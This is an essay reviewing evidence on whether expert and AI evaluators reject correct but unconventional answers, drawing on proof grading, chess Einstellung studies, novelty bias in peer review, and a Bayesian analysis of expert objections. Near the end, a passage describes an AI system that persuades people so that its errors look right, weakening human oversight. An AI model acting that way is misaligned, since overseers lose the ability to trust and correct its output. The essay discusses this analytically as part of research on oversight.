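Mathematicians agree fairly well when they grade proofs, which requires them to judge the reasoning itself. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked mathematicians to write research-level problems and score AI models' solutions from 0 to 3, without knowing which model wrote each one. In a small check, several people graded the same solutions and agreed on the score about 90% of the time. They agreed less often about finer points, such as whether a solution contained a useful insight.

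Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had five experts grade 435 AI-written proofs of competition problems from 0 to 7. Of these proofs, 41% were graded by more than one expert, and the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts had practised together beforehand and were told to give credit for valid methods that differed from the official solution. Many of the proofs were poor, which probably made agreement easier.

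High agreement between experts does not rule out a shared mistake, since two mathematicians who distrust an unfamiliar method may both reject a correct proof that uses it. To measure how often this happens, researchers would need a set of unconventional proofs known to be correct, which neither study had.

Automatic graders are nearly as good as people at checking short answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google DeepMind grader with human experts on olympiad problems. The grader rejected 8 of 525 correct answers (1.5%) and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones.

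Luong and colleagues also built a grader for whole proofs. Its average scores for different models closely tracked the human ones, but they report that it could be "overly punitive" toward correct but unconventional solutions. They don't say how often. In their worked example, a model solved a geometry problem by a route that neither the official solution nor the marking guidelines anticipated, but its main lemma was false as stated because it left out a condition. Adding the condition immediately repaired the proof, so the human grader gave the solution 6 out of 7. The automatic grader gave this real error too much weight and treated the whole solution as wrong, which is not quite a false rejection of a correct answer.

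The grader's instructions may explain some of its harshness. They allow one point for partial progress, but only if the guidelines for that problem explicitly mention that progress. A promising start on an unexpected route therefore usually gets nothing, even when an equally promising start on the expected route could earn the point. Human olympiad graders work from similar guidelines, but Luong and colleagues say that solutions completely outside them are rare.

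A grader's strictness also depends on what it reads before marking. Ma and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model grade proofs that experts had already scored. With only basic instructions, o3 gave 0.9 points more than the experts on average. It gave 0.5 points more when it also had the official solution, and 0.4 points less when it instead had a marking scheme. With both, its average almost exactly matched the experts'.

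AI judges seem to be too lenient more often than too harsh. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with 48 human experts on proofs of university-level problems. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Several of the other AI judges also gave higher marks than the experts. The experts had instructions to give full marks to any complete proof, even if it took a different path from the official solution, so they had no obvious reason to be harsher on unusual work.

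### One rejection among 371 different routes

The most direct evidence on unusual methods comes from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), who had AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* without seeing the traditional proofs. Their paper, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, compares the results with Thomas Heath's English translation. Three runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,395 proofs, and an AI judge flagged 29 of them as wrong.

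Two members of the research team with mathematical training reviewed all 29. They confirmed 26 errors and overturned three verdicts, all on a pair of neighbouring propositions about square numbers. Heath's traditional proofs also cover cubes, which the propositions do not require. The AI answers proved exactly what was required, but the judge had mistaken the missing cubes for a gap.

About a tenth of the judge's rejections were therefore wrong. But if the proofs it accepted were sound, it rejected only 3 of about 1,370 correct proofs. The model took a different route from Heath's in 371 of the 1,395 proofs, and only one of the three wrongly rejected proofs was among these.

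This rate is probably too low to apply elsewhere. The judge had instructions to presume each proof valid and reject it only for a short list of defects. It could also take the truth of each proposition as given, which is not possible with an open problem. A route that differs from Heath's may still be familiar to mathematicians from another textbook. The two reviewers checked only 18 of the accepted proofs that took a different route and found no errors, but with a sample that small, as many as one in seven of the accepted proofs could still be wrong.

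### Planted errors and long explanations

The *EduPanel* study tested whether experts would notice errors planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. The experts, 12 people with teaching experience, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

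The researchers had changed 26 of the AI judge's scores by at least two points, making 17 too harsh and 9 too generous. They kept only errors that a viewer could confirm from the video, and they warned the experts that the AI judge could be wrong. The experts usually agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating. Using their agreement to distinguish the two gave an AUC of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. Since the planted errors were large and easy to check, experts may well do worse on subtler mistakes.

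An expert's disagreement with a correct rating is harder to interpret, because the expert may just have held a different opinion. Teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, and the typical expert, rating alone, was 0.87 points away from the group's consensus, compared with 0.85 for the AI judge. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it was within one point of a score that one of them chose after reading the experts' ratings and the AI judge's comments.

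Some AI overseers reject most of the correct work they see. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, overseers saw either no account of how carefully a model had checked its recommendation, a four-step summary, a walk through every requirement, or the same walk with a claim to have re-examined one requirement. Each step up this scale raised the odds that an overseer would reject a correct recommendation by about 44%. The most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two Anthropic models hardly changed, so the effect depends heavily on which model is the overseer.

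Chen and colleagues used ordinary recommendations, and all of the explanations came from templates. But an unusual answer usually needs more explanation than a familiar one. If overseers treat every extra claim as another thing to doubt, they could reject a correct unusual answer partly because its explanation is thorough.

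## Does expertise make people miss better solutions?

An expert who meets an unusual answer often already has the usual one in mind, which can make the unusual one harder to judge. Most of the evidence comes from chess, where strong players often miss the best move once they have noticed a good one, though the very strongest miss it least often. But the experiments mainly tested whether players could find a better solution, whereas an expert evaluator is given a solution and must decide whether it is correct.

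### Luchins's water jars

The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles in which people had to measure out an exact amount of water by filling, emptying and pouring between three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one with jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

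Luchins began with five water-jar puzzles that can be solved by filling the second jar, then pouring off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. The next two puzzles also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the longer method still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of participants missed the shortcut.

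Luchins then set a puzzle that only the shortcut could solve. If the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25, for example, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64% failed this puzzle, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five introductory puzzles.

Crooks and McNeil later varied the number of practice puzzles from none to 40 and found that people became steadily less flexible as they practised more, whereas Luchins had reported that extra practice made no difference. Experts' years of practice may not have the same effect, because the people in these experiments had practised a single trick, while experts know many methods, including some that beginners have never heard of.

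### A mate in five and a mate in three

Pertti Saariluoma found the same effect in chess players in 1990. He gave six of them positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar better one, and they chose the better one only 11% of the time. Six comparable players saw nearly the same positions, changed so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the best solution 69% of the time. His players were fairly weak, though, and he had asked for quick answers.

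Bilalić and colleagues gave 34 stronger players unlimited time to find the shortest forced checkmate for White in a position that had two. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that children learn at chess clubs. White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's escape square, then mates with a knight. The other was less familiar and took three moves. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw the same position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

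| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short mate when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
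| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

The researchers measured the loss of strength by comparing results with and without the familiar mate on the board. With it, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. Each gap is three standard deviations, or 600 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score about 3% of the points against them.

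These figures come from one position and small groups, with 6 to 11 players at each of the four expert levels. The lowest comparison, between candidate masters and class C players, is also uninformative about the size of the gap because both groups scored zero. A second experiment was more convincing, with four other positions, 36 new experts and the more natural instruction to find the best move. The best move was found by 92% of the international masters and grandmasters, 69% of the masters and 35% of the candidate masters. Class A, B and C players scored 91%, 66% and 47% when the familiar move was unavailable, so the gap was again about three standard deviations.

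In the first experiment, every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter, so those who failed had not simply stopped at the first solution. They searched for 8 or 9 seconds, and those who succeeded took between 7 and 10. The difficulty of the better solution also mattered. On a fifth, easier position in the second experiment, all the experts found the best move despite the familiar alternative, and only weaker players missed it.

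### Where the players looked

To find out why the search failed, the same psychologists recorded the eye movements of new groups of candidate masters (*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010). They compared how long players looked at three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and four that mattered only for the shorter one. Players who said they were looking for a shorter mate kept looking at the squares for the smothered mate and spent little time on the ones they needed. Players who saw only the version without the smothered mate looked at both sets about equally at first, then settled on the right squares shortly before they announced the solution.

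Bilalić and colleagues conclude that recognising a situation brings up stored knowledge about it, which directs attention to the features that fit that knowledge. The player then sees more support for the first idea and little that would suggest another. The effect lasted even after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had struggled with the two-mate position needed 78 seconds to solve the version with only the short mate, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who had not seen the earlier one.

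Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, repeated the experiment with 17 expert and 17 novice players. In one position, a familiar-looking attack in a corner offered a good move, but there was a better move elsewhere. Players who chose the familiar move kept looking at that corner, while the experts who found the better move gradually looked away. Two of the experts and four of the novices who chose the familiar move had not ruled out checkmate, although a defending piece prevented it.

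The familiar move was a blunder in three other positions, and none of the experts played it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players have a reason to look again when a move visibly fails, but not when it works reasonably well. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the positions in the 2008 study also had a familiar move that lost by force. The grandmasters and international masters did worse on that position than on any of the other three, and only 13% of the candidate masters solved it. A bad familiar move probably prompts players to look for a better one only if they can see that it is bad.

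They also point out a weakness in the eye-tracking evidence. A player may look back at a region to plan how a new move will affect the pieces there, so time spent looking does not always mean the player is stuck. The experts who found the better move made many short visits to the corner, more than those who chose the familiar one.

In 2010, Bilalić and colleagues proposed that the same mechanism could explain many other biases, such as people's habit of seeking evidence for what they already believe. In a 2014 magazine article, Bilalić and McLeod wrote that many of these biases are variations of the Einstellung effect. The resemblance is plausible, but they offered no eye-tracking evidence from those other settings. One of their best examples is radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray and miss a second, but Sheridan and Reingold describe the cause of that error as controversial.

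### The case for entrenchment and the grandmasters' results

Some psychologists have argued that expertise itself can make people miss better solutions. Robert Sternberg wrote in 1996 that an expert can become "so entrenched in a point of view" that it is hard to see things differently. Erik Dane developed the idea in 2010 under the name cognitive entrenchment. One argument for it is that long practice turns a method into a habit, which is quick and takes little effort but is hard to stop. An expert would then do worse than a beginner whenever a familiar-looking problem needed a different method.

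Some evidence suggests that it does. In one study that Bilalić and colleagues review, researchers changed the rules of bridge, and deep changes gave experts more trouble than they gave novices. In another, people who knew a lot about baseball did worse than others at finding a word that linked several given words when those words misleadingly suggested baseball. Bilalić and colleagues object that the participants weren't experts at either task, because bridge with new rules is a new game, which the bridge experts still played better than the novices, and knowing about baseball doesn't make someone good at word puzzles.

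The chess experiments tested players within their own field, and the stronger players were less likely to get stuck. In the first experiment, the odds of finding the short mate were 3.67 times higher for a player rated 100 points above another. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is "not less expertise but more". Expertise seems both to cause the effect and to reduce it. Players can't fixate on the smothered mate until they have learned it, but a grandmaster knows so many other patterns that one of them may also come to mind.

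The result of Sheridan and Reingold's first position is consistent with the earlier study, even though the familiar move attracted as many experts as novices (eight of 17 in each group). Their experts had an average rating of 2223, between the earlier study's candidate masters and masters. The other nine experts (53%) found the better move, which is between the 35% and 69% that those two groups scored in the second experiment. Players at this level are still vulnerable to the familiar move. The protection appears mainly among people far above it, and most professionals who check AI output are unlikely to be the grandmasters of their field.

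The results may slightly overstate how reliably grandmasters find the short mate. All six found it, but in the statistical model that Bilalić and colleagues fitted to the whole group, a typical grandmaster has only a 64% chance of doing so. The study also compared different people rather than following the same players as they improved, so it can't rule out that players who were already flexible are the ones who become grandmasters.

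A more serious limitation is that the "unfamiliar" solutions were unfamiliar mainly to weaker players. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters saw the best move immediately half of the time, before they noticed the supposedly familiar one. Stronger players also did better when they did not see it at once. In three of the positions, the top group eventually found the best move in 11 of 12 such cases, compared with 13 of 24 for masters and 11 of 32 for candidate masters. But these players had built their knowledge from positions that people had played, and an AI system's answer may be new to everyone. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas missed many of its continuations at first.

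Showing people a better method helps them use it, but perhaps doesn't help them find others. Saariluoma let players practise one of two shorter solutions to a problem. When given the original problem again, they used the solution they had practised but still missed the other one. The Go professionals who took up openings from AlphaGo's successors could likewise have replaced one set of habits with another.

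### Finding a solution and judging one

Judging an answer is often easier than finding it. Once someone points out a mate in three, a chess player can play through the moves and confirm that it works. Bilalić and colleagues showed both mates to 12 experts and asked them to guess how many players would find the shorter one. The experts could see that the shorter mate was good, but they underestimated how hard it was to find. They predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, and one commented that no master would miss it. The actual figures were 18% and 0%.

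The third experiment in the same study is closer to a false rejection. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw three positions in a row. In the first, advancing a certain pawn was the right plan. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the advance was a mistake. In the third, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, and the advance was correct again. All 12 players solved the first two positions. Four of the five grandmasters solved the third, and the other eight players failed.

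Most of the players mentioned the pawn advance in the third position but wrongly rejected it as a bad plan. They had a good reason for rejecting it a few minutes earlier, and they applied the same reason to a position where it no longer held. Because they were thinking aloud, their verdicts were recorded before anyone told them the answer.

The example is limited because the players were judging their own idea, a standard plan for the opening, and the second position had just primed them to reject it. The evidence that the plan was correct is also weaker than for a forced mate, because it rests on analysis that the researchers prepared with an international master. Still, the example suggests that fixation would do little harm when experts can verify an answer step by step, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It could do much more harm when they must evaluate an answer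 from experience, as with Move 37, whose value depended on how the whole board would develop.

Bilalić and McLeod also told players who had missed the short mate that it had been possible on the earlier board. One exclaimed, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that the two problems must be different because he would have noticed something so simple. He was rejecting a correct claim, but this is one remark in a magazine article, and he was relying on his memory of a board that he could have checked.

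Sheridan and Reingold had three international masters and two grandmasters rate each move the participants chose on a scale from 1 to 10, and two chess programs scored the same moves. The expert participants' moves scored higher than the novices' by both measures, so the raters and the programs agreed at least broadly. But the ratings were used to score the participants, and a group average could hide a few good moves that the raters undervalued because they looked strange.

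The order in which an expert sees possible answers could matter as much as the expert's skill. According to Bilalić and McLeod, a doctor who takes over a patient may overlook contradictory symptoms because a colleague has already made a diagnosis. If an AI system's answer has the same effect as the colleague's diagnosis, an expert who reads it before thinking about the problem would be more likely to accept a wrong answer, while one who has already settled on the usual solution would be more likely to reject a correct but unusual one.

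Researchers could test this by giving experts a mix of correct and wrong unconventional answers, and having half of the experts solve each problem before seeing the answer. If solving first only made experts stricter, it would change their criterion *c* but not their sensitivity *d′*. If it kept them from noticing why an answer worked, *d′* would also fall, and asking them to be more open-minded would not be enough to correct it.

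## Do expert reviewers mark down novel work?

Peer review provides far more data on how experts treat unfamiliar ideas than the chess experiments do, but the results conflict. Medical researchers gave the most novel grant proposals lower scores, but a group of 49 journals accepted the most novel manuscripts more often than the least novel ones. One plausible reason is that only the manuscripts came with results.

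### Grant proposals at a medical school

The strongest evidence that reviewers mark down novelty comes from a real grant competition, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). An American medical school offered money for research on hormone-related disease and received 150 short proposals. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 accomplished scientists at the school, only some of whom worked on the disease. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

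A librarian labelled each proposal with standard keywords from the index of medical literature, about 12 on average. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in any earlier indexed paper. They measured a reviewer's closeness to a proposal by comparing its keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, with the closest reviewers scoring a proposal about 0.9 points lower than the most distant ones, after adjusting for differences between proposals and between reviewers. Because reviewers were assigned at random, closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws, and they found no sign that reviewers were protecting their own research area. But nobody knew how good the proposals were,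 so the distant reviewers could have been too generous or the specialists too strict.

Novelty also had a large effect. A straight-line estimate put the most novel proposals 2.67 points below the least novel ones. That estimate is a poor summary because scores rose with novelty at first and fell mainly for the most novel fifth of the proposals. The specialists did not penalise novelty noticeably more than the other reviewers did.

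The researchers could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for the topic, the length and the applicant's publication record. The adjustment limited this part of the analysis to 689 of the 2,130 reviews. They concede that highly novel proposals may simply have been less likely to succeed.

### Novel papers and slow recognition

If reviewers undervalue novel work, some of it should do better later than its initial reception suggests. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) looked for this pattern in research articles from 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more credit when the journals came from distant fields.

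One of their examples is a paper reporting that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off. The paper cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, nine of them new. The discovery later prompted many studies of the drug as a cancer treatment.

Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in their field and year, according to the team's summary for Social Science Space (2016). That is a chance of roughly 1.4% instead of 1%. Their citation counts were also 15% more spread out, which made them riskier.

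The team wrote on VoxEU that highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited for the first three years, and more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to gain a clear advantage. The extra citations came from other fields, and novel papers were no more likely than others to be highly cited in their own field. LSE's *Bias against novelty in science* (2016) reports that journals publishing highly novel papers also had an impact factor (the average number of recent citations per article) 18% lower than journals publishing comparable papers.

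This looks like undervaluation, but the study included only published papers. If journals demand more of novel manuscripts, those they publish will be unusually good, and their later success will make novel work in general look more promising than it is. The novelty measure also relies partly on hindsight, because it counted a new combination of journals only if another paper reused it within three years. This excluded some novel papers that nobody followed up, although Wang and colleagues also tried other versions of the measure.

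### Highly cited papers that journals had rejected

*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2014) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 later appeared elsewhere. The journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, and editors had turned down 12 of those without sending them to reviewers.

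This is weaker evidence against the editors than it sounds, because the journals rejected nearly everything. If they had picked 62 of the published papers at random, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. The result suggests that the editors were poor at spotting the most popular papers, but not that they were biased against them. Siler and colleagues also did not measure novelty, so the 14 may have been quite conventional. *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014) reports that the researchers acknowledged the journals may have rejected some manuscripts because they suited a specialist journal better.

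Overall, the journals' decisions predicted citations well. Accepted papers were cited more than rejected ones, and manuscripts with better reviews were cited more than those with worse ones. Other fields show the same pattern. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, a study of ecology, found that rejected papers later received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research on leading economics journals in which reviewers' scores predicted citations even among rejected papers.

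### Forty-nine journals that favoured novelty

In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether journals reject novel manuscripts, using editorial records for about 27,000 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. Like Wang and colleagues, they looked at pairs of journals in each reference list, but measured how unusual each pair was compared with random citing. They scored a paper's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its typical ones, so the same paper could score high on both.

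The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, a substantial advantage given the average acceptance rate of 32%. Conventionality helped even more. The journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional fifth, although *Cell* accepted less conventional work more often. Manuscripts that combined something unusual with a familiar background generally did best.

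The advantage of novel manuscripts came mainly from the editors. Outside reviewers showed no clear preference for or against novelty, except at the physics journals, where they slightly favoured it. Among manuscripts with equally good reviews, the acceptance rate was 7 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel, and at *Cell* the gap was 18 points. Reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about conventional ones. These results are hard to reconcile with a general aversion to unfamiliar work, which should have affected reviewers and editors alike.

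The researchers usually needed a published version of a paper to calculate its novelty, so rejected manuscripts that were never published dropped out. The sample lacks about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions and most of the 44,350 submissions to the physics journals. If the most novel rejected papers were also the least likely to find another publisher, the study overstates how well novel papers fare. Authors may also have changed their references during review, which could change a paper's measured novelty. The researchers checked this with 2,778 *Cell* papers whose original manuscripts they had. Novelty scores before and after review were closely correlated (0.75), and novelty at submission still predicted acceptance.

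Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) describes research on about 700,000 published papers, in which the more novel ones took longer to get through the journals.

### Why the results differ

The studies examined different kinds of work and used different definitions of novelty.

| Work | Measure of novelty | How the most novel work fared |
|---|---|---|
| 150 grant proposals | Share of keyword pairs new to the medical literature | Lower scores |
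| Articles published in 2001 | Journals never before cited together | Slow recognition, then more highly cited papers |
| Submissions to three medical journals | None | Unknown |
| Submissions to 49 journals | Journals rarely cited together | Higher acceptance rate |

All of the measures count unusual combinations, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they found the work novel. A routine study that borrows a technique from a distant field would score high. A short counterexample to a famous conjecture would surprise specialists, but it might score low because it cites only the usual journals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs can also come from a new observation or instrument, which their measure would miss. The evidence therefore applies more to unusual mixtures of topics than to answers that contradict what experts believe.

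Teplitskiy and colleagues explain the difference between grants and papers with a model by Gross and Bergstrom, which assumes that reviewers are unbiased and value research that changes their minds. A claim can change their minds only if they doubt it at first. The author of a finished paper can overcome that doubt with results, but a grant applicant has only the idea. The same reviewers would therefore reject a surprising proposal and later welcome the resulting paper.

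This explanation fits both sets of findings, but the two studies also differed in field, measure and decision-makers. If it is right, an AI system's unusual answer should be received better when it comes with a proof or a test result. Mathematicians' quick acceptance of the Jacobian counterexample is consistent with that.

Citations are a separate problem because they measure how much other scientists use a paper, not whether it is correct. Critics can cite a wrong paper many times, while a correct one can go uncited. An editor who rejected a paper that later became popular also may not have judged it wrong, so none of the 14 medical papers counts as a false rejection without further evidence. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that if reviewers and citers are similar people, it would be inconsistent for them to reject novelty in review but reward it with citations. Wang and colleagues found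 that novel papers got their extra citations from other fields, which casts doubt on that similarity.

### A hidden bias against creative ideas

Uncertainty may lead reviewers to mark down novel work. In a laboratory study, *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) suggested that people who feel uncertain come to dislike creative ideas without admitting it. They used an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words. Someone who sorts faster when "novel" shares a key with "poison" than with "sunshine" supposedly associates novelty with bad things.

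In the first experiment, 28 of the 73 participants learned that they might win extra money in a lottery, which was meant to make them feel uncertain. On the test they leaned toward practicality over creativity, while the others leaned toward creativity. When asked directly, the two groups reported liking creativity about equally.

In the second experiment, 140 undergraduates wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has only one correct solution or that every problem has more than one. They then rated an idea for a running shoe that adjusted the thickness of its fabric to cool the foot. Students who had argued for one correct solution rated the idea 5.06 out of 7 for creativity, while the others rated it 5.76. The students who had argued for one solution also showed more hidden bias on the test.

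The experiment provides little evidence about expert reviewers. The participants were not experts, and they judged one product idea that had no right answer. They also rated how creative the shoe was, not how good it was, so a lower score means they failed to recognise novelty, not that they punished it. The hidden attitude explained only about an eighth of the gap between the groups, which shrank from 0.64 to 0.56 points when the researchers took it into account.

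### Penalty or fair discount?

A novelty penalty is a lower rating for work because it is unfamiliar, with its quality held equal. A reviewer can also have a fair reason to score novel work lower. Suppose a routine project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 5 points, and an unusual one has a 20% chance of producing something worth 10. Their expected values are 4 and 2, so scoring the unusual project at 2 is fair, while scoring it at 1 adds a penalty.

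The grant experiment cannot fully separate the two, because the proposals' true prospects are unknown. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), an earlier draft of the study, estimated that a proposal one standard deviation more novel than another would rank 4.5 percentile points lower, and that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the drop. This makes it less likely that reviewers were marking novel proposals down only for practical risk. However, a feasible project can still be unlikely to find anything, and reviewers may be wrong about what is feasible.

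A funder could test whether reviewers mark down novel work by funding a random selection of proposals, whatever their scores, and following them to completion. If novel projects did better on average than routine projects with the same score, the reviewers had marked them too low. If the two did equally well, the novel projects' lower scores were fair. Comparing only projects that reviewers had chosen to fund would not be enough because, like published papers, they are a biased sample.

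Researchers can hold quality equal by using questions with known answers. They could give experts correct and wrong answers, half of each in a familiar style and half in an unusual one, and tell them that half of the answers in each style are correct. The experts would then have no statistical reason to be stricter with the unusual answers. If they still rejected more of the correct unusual answers, the researchers could compare *d′* and *c* for the two styles to find out whether the experts were worse at judging the unusual answers or just stricter with them.

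People wrote all the proposals and papers in these studies, so the results do not show how reviewers would react to work labelled as AI-written. The grant reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, so their lower scores for novel proposals cannot have been a reaction to the author's name. A reviewer who knows that an AI system wrote an answer might mark it down for that reason too, or might trust it more. This would be easier to test than the effect of novelty, because researchers can label the same text "AI" or "human" at random.

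## When is it rational to doubt an answer that looks wrong?

A grant reviewer may be justified in scoring an unusual project lower because such projects usually fail, and an expert may be justified in doubting an AI system's unusual answer for the same reason. How much the expert doubts it should depend on how often the system is right. If it is right often enough, most of the expert's objections will be mistaken, however competent the expert is, because the system makes few errors to catch. Rejecting the answer may still be sensible if a wrong one would do serious harm.

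### How likely an objection is to be mistaken

Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The starting probability is the prior, which is how probable an evaluator thinks a claim is before examining the evidence for it. In this case the claim is that the system's answer is correct, and the evidence is that it looks wrong to the expert. With the bar standing for "given", the theorem is

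$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{looks wrong}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})\,P(\text{looks wrong}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{looks wrong})}.$$

Suppose a share *a* of the system's answers are correct. A share *f* of the correct answers look wrong to the expert, and so does a share *h* of the wrong ones. Correct answers that look wrong then make up *a* × *f* of all the answers, and wrong answers that look wrong make up (1 − *a*) × *h*. Adding the two gives the bottom line of the theorem, so the chance that an answer is correct although the expert thinks it wrong is

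$$\frac{a f}{a f + (1-a)\,h}.$$

The table is only an illustration. Its values for *f* (10%) and *h* (44%) are the rates at which the *EduPanel* experts objected to an AI judge's output, and its values for the system's accuracy are invented.

| System's accuracy | Correct answers that look wrong, per 1,000 answers | Wrong answers that look wrong, per 1,000 answers | Share of objections that are mistaken |
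|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 418 | 1% |
| 50% | 50 | 220 | 19% |
| 80% | 80 | 88 | 48% |
| 95% | 95 | 22 | 81% |
| 99% | 99 | 4 | 96% |

The expert is equally skilled in every row. Once the system's accuracy passes about 81%, most of the objections are mistaken.

An expert's objection can still be useful when the answer is probably correct. If the system is right 95% of the time, an objection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 5% to 19%, which may be a good reason to check it again.

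The strength of the objection also matters. This expert is 4.4 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a correct one (44% against 10%), so an objection divides the odds that the answer is correct by 4.4. Experts can hardly ever point to a specific step that fails when the answer is correct. If they do so for only one correct answer in a thousand, and *h* is still 44%, then an answer from a 95%-accurate system has a 4% chance of being correct after such an objection. An amateur who could see that KataGo's ring of stones was running out of liberties was therefore right to disregard the program's superhuman record.

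### The case for doubt

The accuracy that matters is the system's accuracy on answers like the one in question, which may be far below its average if the answer is unusual. If a system gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them correct, and 30 of its 40 unusual answers are wrong, it is 95% accurate overall but only 25% accurate on unusual answers. With the same *f* and *h*, only 7% of objections to those unusual answers would be mistaken. Correct answers probably look wrong more often when they are unusual, but tripling *f* to 30% raises the figure only to 19%. These numbers are also invented, and developers rarely publish a system's accuracy on unusual answers separately.

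A good record may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Developers measure accuracy on questions with known answers, but people most want help with questions whose answers aren't known. The pneumonia networks did well at the hospitals that supplied their training images but worse elsewhere. A doctor in Indiana who relied on the published score would have started out too confident in the networks' answers.

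Experts also know things that a system's record doesn't show, including when a question can't be answered by reasoning alone. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 AI models and a group of specialists to predict the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They wrote 405 questions from papers published after March 2025, so that the models could not have seen the results in training, and turned off web search. Each specialist answered questions in their own subfield, and three quarters had doctorates.

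The models predicted the experimental results correctly between 14% and 26% of the time and the specialists about 20%, so an objection from either would have been poor evidence on its own. But both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible, while the models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

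The models also did better on questions that the specialists had rated feasible. In terms of the formula, the specialists could estimate *a* for a particular question better than the models could. That skill is useful for an overseer, but it is different from spotting an error, since the specialists never saw the models' answers. Few of the questions can have been easy for the specialists, because they averaged 20%, so at most about a fifth of their answers could have been in a group that was 80% correct. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and developers have since released stronger ones that may judge their own predictions better.

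A system that has learned to persuade people is a harder case because its errors look right, which lowers *h*. If *h* fell from 44% to 10%, the same as *f*, neither an objection nor the expert's approval would be evidence, and the formula would return *a*. For a system that is right half the time, the share of fine-looking answers that are wrong would rise from 38% at the original rates to 50% at the lower *h*. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI adviser argued for one answer to each question. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and their accuracy fell as a result. An expert dealing with such a system has reason to doubt the answers that look right as well.

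### Counting a prior twice

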